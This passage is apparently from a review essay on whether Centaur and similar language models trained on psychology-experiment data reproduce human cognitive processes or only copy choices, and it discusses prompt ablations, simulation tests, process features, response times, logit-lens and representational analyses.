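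The new story changed the two-step task, in which one choice leads to a second choice that may earn a reward. Participants in the Psych-101 version travel by spaceship to planets in search of treasure, while those in the new version travel by magic carpet. Centaur's lead over Llama was 0.12, nearly as large as its lead with new people, so it can't have depended on the words "spaceship" and "planet". But copying could still easily produce this result. A model that had learned how often people repeat a rewarded choice in one version could apply the same tendency in the other.

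The three-option task, known as Maggie's farm, adds an option to the horizon task. Psych-101 contained bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, so this test fills a gap within the training data more than it goes beyond that data. The cognitive model was also a weak baseline. Binz and colleagues used parameters fitted to the horizon task, and the model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among three options. Llama's score of 0.62 is a more useful comparison, and Centaur clearly beat it.

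Logical reasoning was the furthest of these tests from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept the subject out of Psych-101. The questions were based on the entrance test for American law schools. Centaur beat Llama again, but its score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of about 19% for the actual response. Such questions normally have five options, and guessing evenly among five would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. The original study was about how well people judge their own performance, so some responses may have been estimates of that performance on a wider scale, which would be harder to predict. Scoring the two kinds of response separately would show whether Centaur predicted anything about people's reasoning or was just less confidently wrong than Llama.

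Binz and colleagues added six experiments, on subjects including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur's lead over Llama was statistically significant in five but not in the sixth, which required long sequences of decisions (p = 0.14).

Binz and colleagues also checked whether Llama had memorised the Psych-101 transcripts during pretraining and found no sign that it had. That check would not detect anything Llama had learned from articles about such experiments, so Llama's own score is still the right baseline.

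A model's success with new people also does not reliably predict its success with new experiments. Oh and Gobet tested their fourteen smaller models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a larger dataset from Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). All fourteen beat the best base model in the study on new people in familiar experiments, but only three did on these new experiments.

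### Human and artificial players

One of Centaur's tests seems to belong in the last row of the first table. In the original study, people playing economic games had to predict the choices of either human players or an artificial agent with matched statistics. They predicted the human players well and the artificial agent poorly. When Binz and colleagues put Centaur in the participants' position, it predicted the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial agent with 35%. They present this as evidence that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour, as it should if it has learned something specific to people.

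If each prediction was a choice between two actions, 35% is worse than guessing. Centaur's answers would then have been systematically wrong, as they might be if it treated the artificial agent as a person. But a model that copied people's answers would have the same successes and failures. Binz and colleagues describe the experiments in this part of their study as part of the training data, so Centaur had learned from people who predicted human players well and the artificial agent badly.

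A better version would remove every session with the artificial agent from Psych-101, retrain Centaur, and test it on those sessions. Centaur would then have to make the same mistakes people make about the artificial agent without having seen any of those mistakes. Even then, it might make them because it treats all players alike, so the test would also need an agent that people do learn to predict.

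Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy "across a series of psychological experiments". The figure comes from this one task and measures how well Centaur predicted the players, not the participants.

### Removing the task from the prompt

Another way to tell copying from human-like processing is to remove information that people need for the task. If the model still predicts well, it must be relying on something else.

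In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) varied the task information and the record of earlier choices separately. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models when the prompt described no task, but it underperformed in other tasks when they removed the earlier choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices.

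Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with three kinds of altered prompt. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one of these, participants decide whether to plant trees in a northern or a southern garden. They press I to accept a tree or J to reject it, and learn from points which trees grow well in which garden. The alterations were as follows:

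- No instructions: the prompt contained only the record of the session, including each tree, each key press and the points.
- A misleading instruction: the same record followed an order to "always output the character J" at the marker that opens each response, whatever came before or after it.
- Choices only: the prompt contained nothing but the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

With no instructions or the misleading one, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, and it beat Llama on two. With choices only, it beat the cognitive models on two. But in all twelve comparisons it did significantly worse than with the original prompt, so it was using the removed information to some extent. Liu and Ding accept this, but conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

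The three conditions differ in how well they support that conclusion. With the instructions removed, the record of the garden task still includes a description of each tree and the points the participant would have earned by planting it, so a person who read a few trials could probably work out the rules. The choices-only condition is much better evidence, because a list of key presses contains no information about trees, gardens or points.

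### How streaks make choices predictable

Suppose someone choosing between two options repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A predictor that always gives 80% to the previous choice, and uses no other information, has an expected negative log-likelihood of

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

Guessing evenly between two options would score 0.69, and the cognitive models averaged 0.56 across Psych-101. The comparison is rough because that average covers many different tasks, but it shows that a predictor can do well without information about the options or the rewards. Regular alternation would also help, since a person who switches 80% of the time is as predictable as one who repeats 80% of the time.

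The streaks often come from people's learning. Someone who finds a good option tends to stay with it, so a run of identical choices already reflects the rewards. A model that predicts the run will continue benefits from the participant's learning without learning from the rewards itself. It could therefore predict choices better than a cognitive model that calculates them from the rewards but gets some of the details wrong.

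Oh and Gobet argue that this can't be the whole explanation for models of Centaur's kind. They altered the prompts for 27 experiments and tested eight of their own models, though not Centaur itself. For each alteration they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for giving every option equal probability. R is 1 if the alteration does not change the model's score and 0 if it brings the score to ln k. For example, if a model scores 0.50 on a task with two options and 0.53 when the instructions are removed, R is about 0.84.

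That was the average when they removed the instructions. They also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", while keeping the layout of each trial. R fell to −0.12, and to −0.26 with only the earlier choices and a minimal instruction. They take this as evidence that neither the earlier choices nor the layout is enough, and that most of the models' success depends on what participants saw and were told.

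The averages make it unlikely that these models rely only on streaks. But a negative R means that a model did worse than guessing, which lack of information alone doesn't explain. A predictor that accounted for the missing information would give even odds and score close to zero. The models weren't trained on prompts like these, so some of the drop is probably due to confident mistakes on unfamiliar text. Retraining a model on the stripped prompts would separate the two causes. Its score would show how much the earlier choices can predict, and the difference between its score and the original model's would show how much the removed information adds.

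Oh and Gobet also report that the strong results from earlier choices alone hold for the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, so the studies are less contradictory than they first appear. Predictions based on streaks can be good in some tasks, particularly those in which people settle on an option, and very poor in others.

Oh and Gobet's other test shuffled the order of earlier trials. The order should not affect the model's predictions in the odd-one-out task, where each trial is independent, but it should in a task about sooner and later rewards, where each offer depends on the previous answer. The fine-tuned models behaved as expected in both tasks. The odd-one-out result is weaker evidence, because a model that ignored the earlier trials would also pass.

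### Whether a predictor should obey the instructions

Liu and Ding expected that a model following the misleading instruction would answer J every time. One could reply that Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and they never received that instruction. The record in the prompt shows them pressing other keys.

A good predictor should quickly stop relying on the instruction to press J if the participant keeps pressing I. Suppose the initial probability that the participant is obedient is 99%, that an obedient participant presses J 99% of the time, and that a disobedient one presses I or J equally often. After the participant presses I once, the probability that they are obedient falls to about 66%. After a second I, it falls to about 4%. From then on, the participant's earlier choices predict their behavior much better than the instruction does, and a model that kept answering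 J would be a bad predictor of people.

This reply seems convincing for most of a session, but not for the first choice, when nothing in the record contradicts the instruction. It also doesn't help someone who wants to use Centaur in place of participants. A simulated session starts with no earlier choices. If a psychologist changes the instructions for a planned experiment, the new instructions may be all that distinguishes it from one in Psych-101, in which case ignoring them would be a serious fault.

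A fairer test would give people the same instruction and compare their choices with the model's. It would also need different wording, because the paper's instruction refers to text markers that participants would never see. Live Science reports the instruction as "Please choose option A", which would have been a more natural test.

Live Science asked the Centaur team about the objections and had received no response by publication. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study. Burr says that four tasks are not enough to refute the wider programme, but that the results shift the burden of proof. His assessment is fair for the claim that Centaur uses instructions as people do. The results are weaker evidence on whether it predicts people well in experiments like those it learned from.

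### Predicting the next choice and generating a whole session

In most of these tests, the model predicts one choice, then receives the participant's actual choice and its outcome before predicting the next. Its mistakes don't accumulate, because each prediction is based on the participant's real history. To simulate a participant, the model has to make each choice based on its own earlier choices and their outcomes.

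Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a reversal task. One option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the probabilities swap halfway through. Suppose that in a session of 100 trials, a participant picks the better option from the start and switches once, three trials after the swap. A rule that always predicts the previous choice again is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. When the same rule has to generate a session, it picks an option at random and never switches, because it cannot learn from rewards.

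Generating a session is therefore a better test of process than predicting from a person's real history. That history already reflects what the person learned, but a model that generates a session has to respond to the rewards itself.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur both ways on three tasks:

- In the reversal task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less clearly to the swap when it generated its own. In some runs it never left its initial option. Llama came closer to the expected pattern.
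- In the horizon task, Centaur predicted people about as well as a specialised model. Its generated choices did not show the human effect of having more choices ahead, or the human rise in good choices as a session continues.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and must work out from feedback when the rule has changed. Centaur had not learned from this task. It kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, far more often than people do. A specialised model was better at both predicting and generating.

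The reversal result needs some caution because the sequences to predict came from a simple learning model, not from people. Namazova and colleagues also used versions of Llama trained to follow instructions, whereas Centaur was built from the version without that training, so the difference between Llama and Centaur doesn't isolate what Psych-101 contributed. In the card-sorting task, the specialised model had an advantage because its parameters were fitted to other people doing the same task. These limitations don't explain why some runs of Centaur never responded to the swap, even though that kind of task was well represented in its training.

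For the horizon task, the result appears to conflict with simulations by Binz and colleagues, in which Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues judged the rewards equivalent because the difference was reliably smaller than 3 points. That criterion was lenient, since 3 points is slightly more than the standard deviation among people. The two studies also used different measures. Only Namazova and colleagues report how choices changed over the session, and two players can earn similar totals even if only one of them improves steadily. Calculating both sets of measures on the same simulated sessions would show whether the findings disagree.

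Binz and colleagues also simulated Centaur on the two-step task, where some people repeat choices that were rewarded and others consider how their first choice leads to the second. Centaur's runs included both strategies and mixtures of them, as the human data do. Matching this variety is harder than matching the average, because a model could match the average with runs that resemble no actual person.

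The most informative result would be a good simulation of an experiment far from the training data. Generating human-like sessions in familiar tasks wouldn't prove human-like processing, since a model could do that by copying how people respond to each kind of history. Failing to generate them wouldn't prove that the model has learned nothing about the process either, because one odd choice can lead to a history unlike any in the training data, which may make the next prediction worse.

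### Theories from simulated participants

An imperfect simulation may still help psychologists find theories that are true of people. Binz and colleagues give an early example, in which participants choose between two products after seeing which of four experts approve of each one. Some experts are more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, produced the hypothesis that people count the approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break ties.

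Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formal model did not. In all of the cases they describe, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit to people's real choices, where lower is better, the score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. Centaur was used to find choices that a better theory could explain, which requires good predictions but not human-like processing.

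Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, relied on Centaur much more heavily. Three of them had helped to build Centaur, and Strittmatter had also worked on the critical study by Namazova and colleagues. In their system, AutoCog, language-model agents work from two competing theories and design experiments to tell them apart. Centaur simulated 25 participants per experiment and provided their answers. Another agent judged which theory had done better, and the system rewrote the weaker one. This cycle ran 25 times without any new human data.

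The task was again to choose between two products, but now with up to five graded ratings instead of approvals. The system started from two simple theories. In Take-The-Best, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable and decide based on the first one that differs. In Tallying, they count how many ratings favour each product. The best final theory combines parts of existing ideas. People check the ratings in order of reliability and may stop at a relatively large difference. Otherwise, they add up all the ratings, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

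Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The error below is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual proportions of people who chose a product. Its square root is roughly the typical error in percentage points.

| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Tallying | 0.161 | 40 points |
| Take-The-Best | 0.110 | 33 points |
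| Second theory found with Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Theories found with people | 0.018 | 13 points |

The theories found with people had the advantage of coming from the same ten experiments, which makes the small remaining gap more impressive. Jagadish and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the criticisms of Centaur, because choosing between theories requires less accuracy than simulating people exactly. If one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose a product and the other predicts 30%, a simulation that gives 65% still favours the right theory when the true figure is 75%.

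The conditions also favoured Centaur. Psych-101 includes the version of the task with approvals, so the graded version was close to the training data. Participants received no feedback, and each trial was independent, so Centaur did not have to learn from rewards or generate a realistic sequence of choices, the abilities on which Namazova and colleagues found it weakest. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move away from the training data, or when the competing theories start to make similar predictions.

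This result is good evidence that Centaur's answers share some regularities with people's in a slightly changed task. It's less clear how much Centaur's training on human choices contributed to the result. Both starting theories ignore the size of the differences between ratings, so almost any sensible theory that used this information might have done better. The agents that wrote the new theories were also language models, and could have drawn on what psychologists have published about such decisions. Running the same system with Llama in Centaur's place, and again with a simple weighted sum of the ratings, would show whether the system needs a simulated participant that has learned from people.

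## Measure how answers are reached as well as which answers are given

Psychologists can't observe mental steps directly, so they infer them from behaviour. Sternberg used response times in the experiment with digit lists. Mistakes can be just as informative. Someone who hears 4-7-2-9 and recalls 4-2-7-9 has kept the digits but lost part of their order, which suggests that memory can lose one without the other. People also tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, and this order effect suggests that memory doesn't treat every item alike. In tasks with feedback, psychologists also look at how people adjust from one trial to the next, for example by slowing down after an error.

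Measures like these are process features, which describe how behaviour unfolds. They can differ between a person and a model even when both get the same score.

### Two players with the same score

Suppose Ann and Ben play a card game with two decks. A card from the good deck wins 80% of the time, and one from the bad deck wins 20%. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) use these odds for two slot machines to compare theories of how people learn.

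Ann stays with a deck after a win and switches after a loss. Ben has already worked out which deck is better and picks it 80% of the time, whether his last card won or lost.

If Ann's last card came from the good deck, there is an 80% chance that it won and she stays. If it came from the bad deck, there is an 80% chance that it lost and she switches. Either way, she picks the good deck next with a probability of 80%, just as Ben does. Both players therefore win 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. In 100 typical rounds, their results would be as follows:

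| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 68 | 68 |
| Stays after a win | 68 (100%) | 52 (76%) |
| Switches after a loss | 32 (100%) | 16 (50%) |
| Stays in total | 68 | 68 |

We can distinguish them only by pairing each deck they chose with the result before it, so even a complete list of their choices would not be enough.

These rates suggest that the players use feedback differently. Ann needs to remember only the last card, whereas Ben relies on a lasting opinion of the decks. In one learning model that Wilson and Collins describe, a player keeps a value for each option and moves it part of the way towards each new result. If the player moves it a tenth of the way, one loss lowers the good deck's value from 0.80 to 0.72, still far above the bad deck's 0.20, so the player usually stays. If the decks secretly swapped places, the players' scores would also differ, because Ann would adapt almost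 at once while Ben would keep choosing the wrong deck until repeated losses changed his opinion.

Matching these rates is a harder test than matching the score, but the rates still measure behaviour, so a model could match them without following the same steps as people.

### Equal scores from people and models

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and three general-purpose AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each model completed the full set 50 times. For each task, the researchers recorded one score, such as accuracy or points won, and process features drawn from earlier research.

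On 13 of the tasks, people's and the models' scores did not differ significantly, and the median difference was very small (d = 0.08). The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to tell people's runs from the models' runs, and tested it on runs it had not seen.

They measured its success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen person a higher "human" rating than a randomly chosen model run. Suppose three people receive ratings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two model runs receive 0.5 and 0.2. The person has the higher rating in five of the six person-run pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

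On the 13 matched tasks, the mean AUC was 0.88 with process features and 0.55 with scores alone. On the other 17 tasks, it was 0.87 with process features and 0.80 with scores.

This is good evidence that these models often reach human-level scores in ways that people don't. It is less clear what the classifiers detected. They usually had several process features but only one score, and almost any extra measurements might have helped them tell models from people. They may also have learned the quirks of three particular models. Some features, such as the precision of mouse clicks, depend on having a hand as well as on thinking.

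Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company whose business is distinguishing people from machines. The company would benefit if process features reliably separated the two, so an independent replication would be valuable. It should also include newer models, since the three in the study date from 2025.

### When process features become training targets

Rmus and colleagues also tested whether training could make models' process features more human-like. They used three tasks that could be written as text: a card game with four decks, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and a task in which players paid to uncover tiles before judging which of two rows had the higher average.

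The researchers fine-tuned five language models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Action-trained models learned to predict each choice a person made, as Centaur did. Process-trained models also learned to match the human averages on a set of process features.

The process-trained models needed an extra term in the loss. At each training step, the model played a complete simulated session, and the researchers estimated its process features from the probabilities it gave to each option. They divided the difference between each feature and the human average by the standard deviation among people, then squared the result. The extra term was a weighted sum of these squares, and the loss combined it with the usual penalty for predicting choices badly.

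For example, suppose people stay after 60% of wins on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model that stays after 90% of wins is 1.5 standard deviations away, so its penalty is 2.25. If it stayed after 70%, the penalty would be 0.25.

To judge the results, the researchers trained another classifier to distinguish the 97 people from eight models that had received neither kind of training. These were the three general-purpose models and the five base models. The table gives the share of sessions that the classifier judged human, averaged over the five model sizes:

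| Features tested | Process-trained | Action-trained | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used in process training | 66% | 42% | 44% |
| Left-out features of the same task | 39% | 34% | 43% |
| Features of a different task | 20% | 17% | Not applicable |

Process training had a large advantage on the features it targeted, but little on the left-out features and almost none on other tasks.

The left-out features might have been harder to match. The action-trained models are a check on this, because they weren't trained directly on any of the features. Their share fell by 8 percentage points from the first row to the second, while the process-trained models' share fell by 27. Most of that larger fall therefore seems to come from training on the features in the first row.

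The problem is clearest in the model with 7 billion parameters. On the targeted features, process training made it more human-like than action training did, with an average distance from people of 0.17 standard deviations compared with 0.27. On the features left out of the loss, process training made it less human-like than action training did, with an average distance of 0.52 compared with 0.23.

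Even process training's small overall advantage on left-out features depends on the measure. Averaged over the five sizes, the distance from people was 0.36 for process training and 0.38 for action training. Rmus and colleagues also report energy distance, which compares whole distributions instead of only their averages. On that measure, the action-trained models were closer to people, at 0.30 compared with 0.40 for the process-trained models.

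The classifier's judgements also need some caution, because it was trained only to distinguish people from eight models. On the targeted features, it classified 90.5% of the largest process-trained model's sessions as human, compared with 74% of the smallest's. Yet the largest model was much further from the human averages, at a distance of 0.40 compared with 0.06 for the smallest. The classifier can apparently label a session as human partly because the session doesn't resemble those eight models.

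### Choose the left-out measures before training

If a model repeats winning choices as often as people do without being trained to, the match may be informative about how the model works. But once the loss penalises every departure from the human rate, a model that only copied people's choices would match it too, so the match is no longer independent evidence.

Leaving some features out of training helps only if the trained features don't determine them. In the card game with two decks, Ben's overall rate of staying follows from his other results:

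0.68 × 0.76 + 0.32 × 0.50 ≈ 0.68

A model trained to match Ben's win-stay and lose-shift rates would therefore also match his overall rate, as long as it won as often as he did, so its success on that left-out feature would be no surprise. Researchers can check for such connections by measuring how well the features used in training predict the left-out ones, both in people and in simulated players that follow different strategies.

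They should also choose the left-out features before training and report all of them, to avoid picking out the few that look human by chance. Rmus and colleagues repeated their test with the features divided in three different ways, which makes their main finding more credible. In each case, the process-trained models were about three to five times as far from people on the left-out features as on the trained ones. The distances for the action-trained models barely changed.

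Centaur's training didn't include process features as separate targets, but researchers calculate features such as the win-stay rate from choices. A model that learns to predict each choice from the previous choices and their results will learn something about repeating a choice after a win. Centaur's 43% on left-out features is therefore better evidence of broad copying than of a human-like process. It was also much closer to people in the tile task (a distance of 0.15) than in the unfamiliar card-sorting test (0.76).

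### Response times predicted from choices

Response times seem to avoid this problem, because Centaur learned from people's choices and not from how long they took. Binz and colleagues tested it on nearly four million response times. They relied on Hick's law, according to which people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. The uncertainty of a choice is its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

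where p is the probability of each option. If a model gives two options 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms). If it gives them 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33, so the law predicts a faster response.

A regression using Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. These figures can include variation explained by stable differences, such as some participants being slower than others, so the gaps between the models are more informative than the 87% itself.

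Da Pelo and colleagues object that the result follows from Centaur's training. If people's response times depend on how uncertain their choices are, a model that copied their choice probabilities will also predict their response times. They add that Centaur's own response time depends on hardware and computing load, not on how difficult a person finds the trial.

Their objection seems right. Binz and colleagues usefully showed that Centaur can predict something beyond choices, but a model that perfectly copied people's choice probabilities would do so too. A better test would use trials on which people are equally uncertain but differ in speed, since copied probabilities could not explain those differences.

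Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the length of this reasoning is a more direct stand-in for thinking time. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes work by de Varda and colleagues, who found that this length correlated with people's average response times across seven kinds of task, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.89.

Question length can account for part of such a correlation. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so the researchers removed its influence from both measures. A clear relationship remained for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B. But almost any solver needs more steps for harder problems, so a person and a model could both slow down on the same problems while solving them in different ways.

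### A time course from the layers of a model

A transformer uses the same number of layers for every word it predicts, so unlike a person, it doesn't take longer over a hard question. But its prediction can settle in an early layer or a late one. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used this variation to derive a time course from 18 language models and two vision models.

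They used a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally converts only its final layer's output into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

When asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, a person may think of Chicago before remembering Springfield. Hu and colleagues calculated how strongly each layer favoured the right answer over the tempting wrong one, as the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Positive values favour Springfield. Suppose the values in five layers are −0.5, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The researchers derived two measures from such a series:

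- Change of mind: how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer at its peak, minus any preference for it that remains at the end. Here it is 2.
- Time to decision: the layer from which the model favours the right answer until the end. Here it is layer 4.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but the change-of-mind measure did not follow this pattern for questions about logical arguments or gender stereotypes. Medium-sized models tended to show the largest changes of mind.

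The researchers then compared the models with people. They recorded the keystrokes of 56 people typing the names of capitals, including how often they pressed backspace. They also used existing data from 108 people who sorted animals into categories with a mouse. When someone classifies a whale as a mammal, the cursor's path may bend towards "fish". Other tasks provided accuracy and response times.

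Hu and colleagues first used a regression to predict each human measure from the model's final output, including its uncertainty and its confidence in the right answer. They then checked whether adding a measure from the model's layers improved the prediction. It did in many cases, including for vision models. But many combinations of model and measure showed almost no relationship, and larger models did not consistently predict people better.

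The models had learned to predict text or recognise images. Nobody had trained them on response times, keystrokes or mouse paths, so they could not have copied these measures from their training targets. Much of the objection to Centaur's response times also does not apply to this result, because the regressions already included the final output.

It still doesn't show that people and models work in the same way. Chicago probably appears more often than Springfield in models' training text, and people probably hear about it more often too. That could lead two very different systems to favor Chicago as an answer. Hu and colleagues are similarly cautious, concluding that the same properties of a question may make it easier or harder for both people and models.

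*PatchLens* (2026) explains that the logit lens shows only what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses, and that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highest halfway through. For models with an available tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, Hu and colleagues found similar results using that method.

Research on reading has tested the idea with stricter controls. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports that predictions from a model's earlier layers better fit fast human responses, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, while predictions from later layers better fit slower responses. In *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), Riccio and Maturo asked whether the depth at which a model settles on each word also matters. They measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives the actual word a low probability,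 and calculated the average depth at which surprisal changed.

Suppose the surprisal of one word starts at 10 and goes to 4, 3, 3 and 3 over four layers, while that of another goes from 10 to 10, 9, 8 and 3. Both words end with the same surprisal, but the average depth of the change is about 0.16 for the first and 0.77 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. In eight collections of English reading times, people spent slightly longer on words whose surprisal settled in later layers, and on the words that followed them.

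The improvement disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks did not produce it. It therefore seems to depend on the sequence of predictions a trained model goes through, not just on its architecture or on having more numbers in the regression. But it added only about 2% as much predictive power as surprisal itself. It also varied between collections, and for two of the three model families it depended on a single collection.

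Both studies used only general-purpose language models, so the similarities arose without fine-tuning on human choices or reading times. To test whether such fine-tuning adds further similarities, researchers could measure a model's layers in the same way before and after training it only on human choices. If the trained model's layers predicted response times better than the base model's, even after accounting for each model's final output, copied choice probabilities could not easily explain the improvement. Training another model on shuffled choices would show how much of the improvement came from further training alone.

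## Look inside the model for a human-like change

The layer at which a prediction settles doesn't show what information the model used, so researchers examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They can compare which items have similar hidden states, train a small model called a probe to predict a particular variable from them, or alter them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Only altering them tests whether the model uses the information they contain.

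### Compare which items the model treats as alike

Nobody knows which number in a model should correspond to which neuron in a brain, so the two can't be matched one by one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relations between items instead:

1. Present the same items to people and to the model.
2. Work out how different each pair of items is for people, from their ratings or brain activity, and for the model, from the distance between hidden states.
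3. Correlate the two lists of differences, often by rank.

Suppose each hidden state in a model contains only two numbers, one for whether something is alive and one for its size. A mouse is (2, 0), an elephant is (2, 1) and a bus is (0, 1).

| Pair | Difference according to people | Distance in the model | Distance after stretching the size number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and elephant | 3 | 1 | 4 |
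| Elephant and bus | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Mouse and bus | 9 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The model puts the pairs in the same order as people do, so the rank correlation is 1. With three items this is weak evidence, because three pairs have only six possible orders and a random model would match one time in six. A study with 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so a chance match is much less likely.

The last column shows a more serious problem. Here the size number is multiplied by 4, and every weight the next layer applies to it is divided by 4. The two operations cancel out, so the model's answers can't change, but the rank correlation with people falls from 1 to 0.5.

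*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this problem in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. RSA reliably reflects what such networks compute only if a constraint, such as keeping the weights small, forces them to have a single similarity structure. Networks that compute the same function under different constraints still don't match perfectly.

Copying a feature can have the same effect as stretching it. Sixteen copies of the size number would change the distances exactly as multiplying it by 4 does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that networks with the same features can have arbitrarily different similarity structures if they contain different numbers of copies of those features. It also shows that parts of a representation that are irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison.

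According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network's representation of a feature depends partly on how complex the feature is and when the network learned it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can mislead when some features dominate for reasons like these. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model look more human or less human just by strengthening one feature.

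RSA can also pick up similarities already in the input. Two photographs of animals on grass share a lot of green, and even a network with random weights may give them similar hidden states. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found that, on a related measure, a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version looked no more alike than two random networks. After a correction for input similarity, the random pair scored 0.43, much lower than the trained pair. A comparison with people should therefore include an untrained network and a test of how much of the match could come from simple properties of the images or words.

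A low similarity score doesn't prove that two systems work differently. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), pairs of networks with nearly identical representations almost always performed similarly, but many pairs with low similarity did too.

### Read out a variable with a probe

A probe tests for one particular piece of information, such as the running value that people may keep for each deck in Ann and Ben's card game. To look for such a value in a language model trained on people's choices, a researcher could do the following:

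1. Give the model records of many sessions and save its hidden state before each choice.
2. Use the theory to calculate the value that each participant should have held at that point.
3. Train a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict this value from the hidden state.
4. Test the probe on other participants' sessions.

If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the value in a form that is easy to extract. But the fine-tuned model may not have learned this information from the human choices, so the researcher should train the same kind of probe on the base model, an untrained model and a model fine-tuned on shuffled choices.

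A probe may also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit the values itself, even if the model doesn't represent them. A hidden state can contain thousands of numbers, so even a linear probe can fit many arbitrary patterns. One check is to assign a made-up value to each history of wins and losses and train a probe to predict those values. If it predicts them almost as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents them.

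A deck's value usually rises after a win, so a probe for that value may only be detecting the last result. Testing the probe on trials where the two don't match, such as after a loss on a deck that has nearly always won, would help show which one it detects.

Even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses the value. Suppose the hidden state contains the deck's value V and the last result R, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The model's score for staying with the deck is

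0 × V + 2 × R

Only the last result affects the model's choice, so it plays like Ann. But a probe can read V perfectly, which makes the model seem to keep a lasting estimate of how good the deck is, as Ben did. RSA has the same weakness, because V affects the distances between hidden states whether or not the next layer uses it.

### Alter a hidden state and watch the behaviour

To find out whether the model uses V, researchers can change it while keeping everything else the same:

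1. Use the human account to predict how behaviour should change if the variable had a different value.
2. Run the model as far as the layer where the probe found the variable.
3. Shift the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with the variable, or replace part of it with the corresponding part from another session.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its choice with the prediction.
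5. Repeat the test with random changes of the same size, to check that the effect doesn't come from simply disturbing the model.

In the example, lowering V from 0.8 to 0.3 leaves the score unchanged, so the model doesn't use V. Changing R from 1 to −1 moves the score from 2 to −2. RSA and probes couldn't have revealed this difference because they examine the hidden state without testing what later layers do with it.

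The human account may also predict how long a change to a deck's value affects choices. Suppose people move the value a tenth of the way towards each new result, with a win counting as 1. After a win, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.82, but if it had first been lowered to 0.3, it would become 0.37. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45, so the change should affect several later choices while gradually fading. A language model might instead recalculate the value from the record in its prompt before each choice, and then the change would affect only one choice. Both procedures could predict people's choices equally well, but only the first updates a stored value, as the theory says people do.

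Of the three methods, this one comes closest to testing strong equivalence, because it checks whether one intermediate state leads to the next in the way the human account requires. If a model trained only to copy human choices passed the test, copying would no longer be a rival explanation at that level of description, because the training would have produced a human-like process.

Interventions can still give misleading results. A large change may create a hidden state that never occurs normally, and the response to it may reveal little about how the model usually works. A change with no effect is also ambiguous, since another part of the model may carry the same information. Researchers also can't edit a deck's value inside a person's head, so the prediction depends on how accurate their theory of human processing is.

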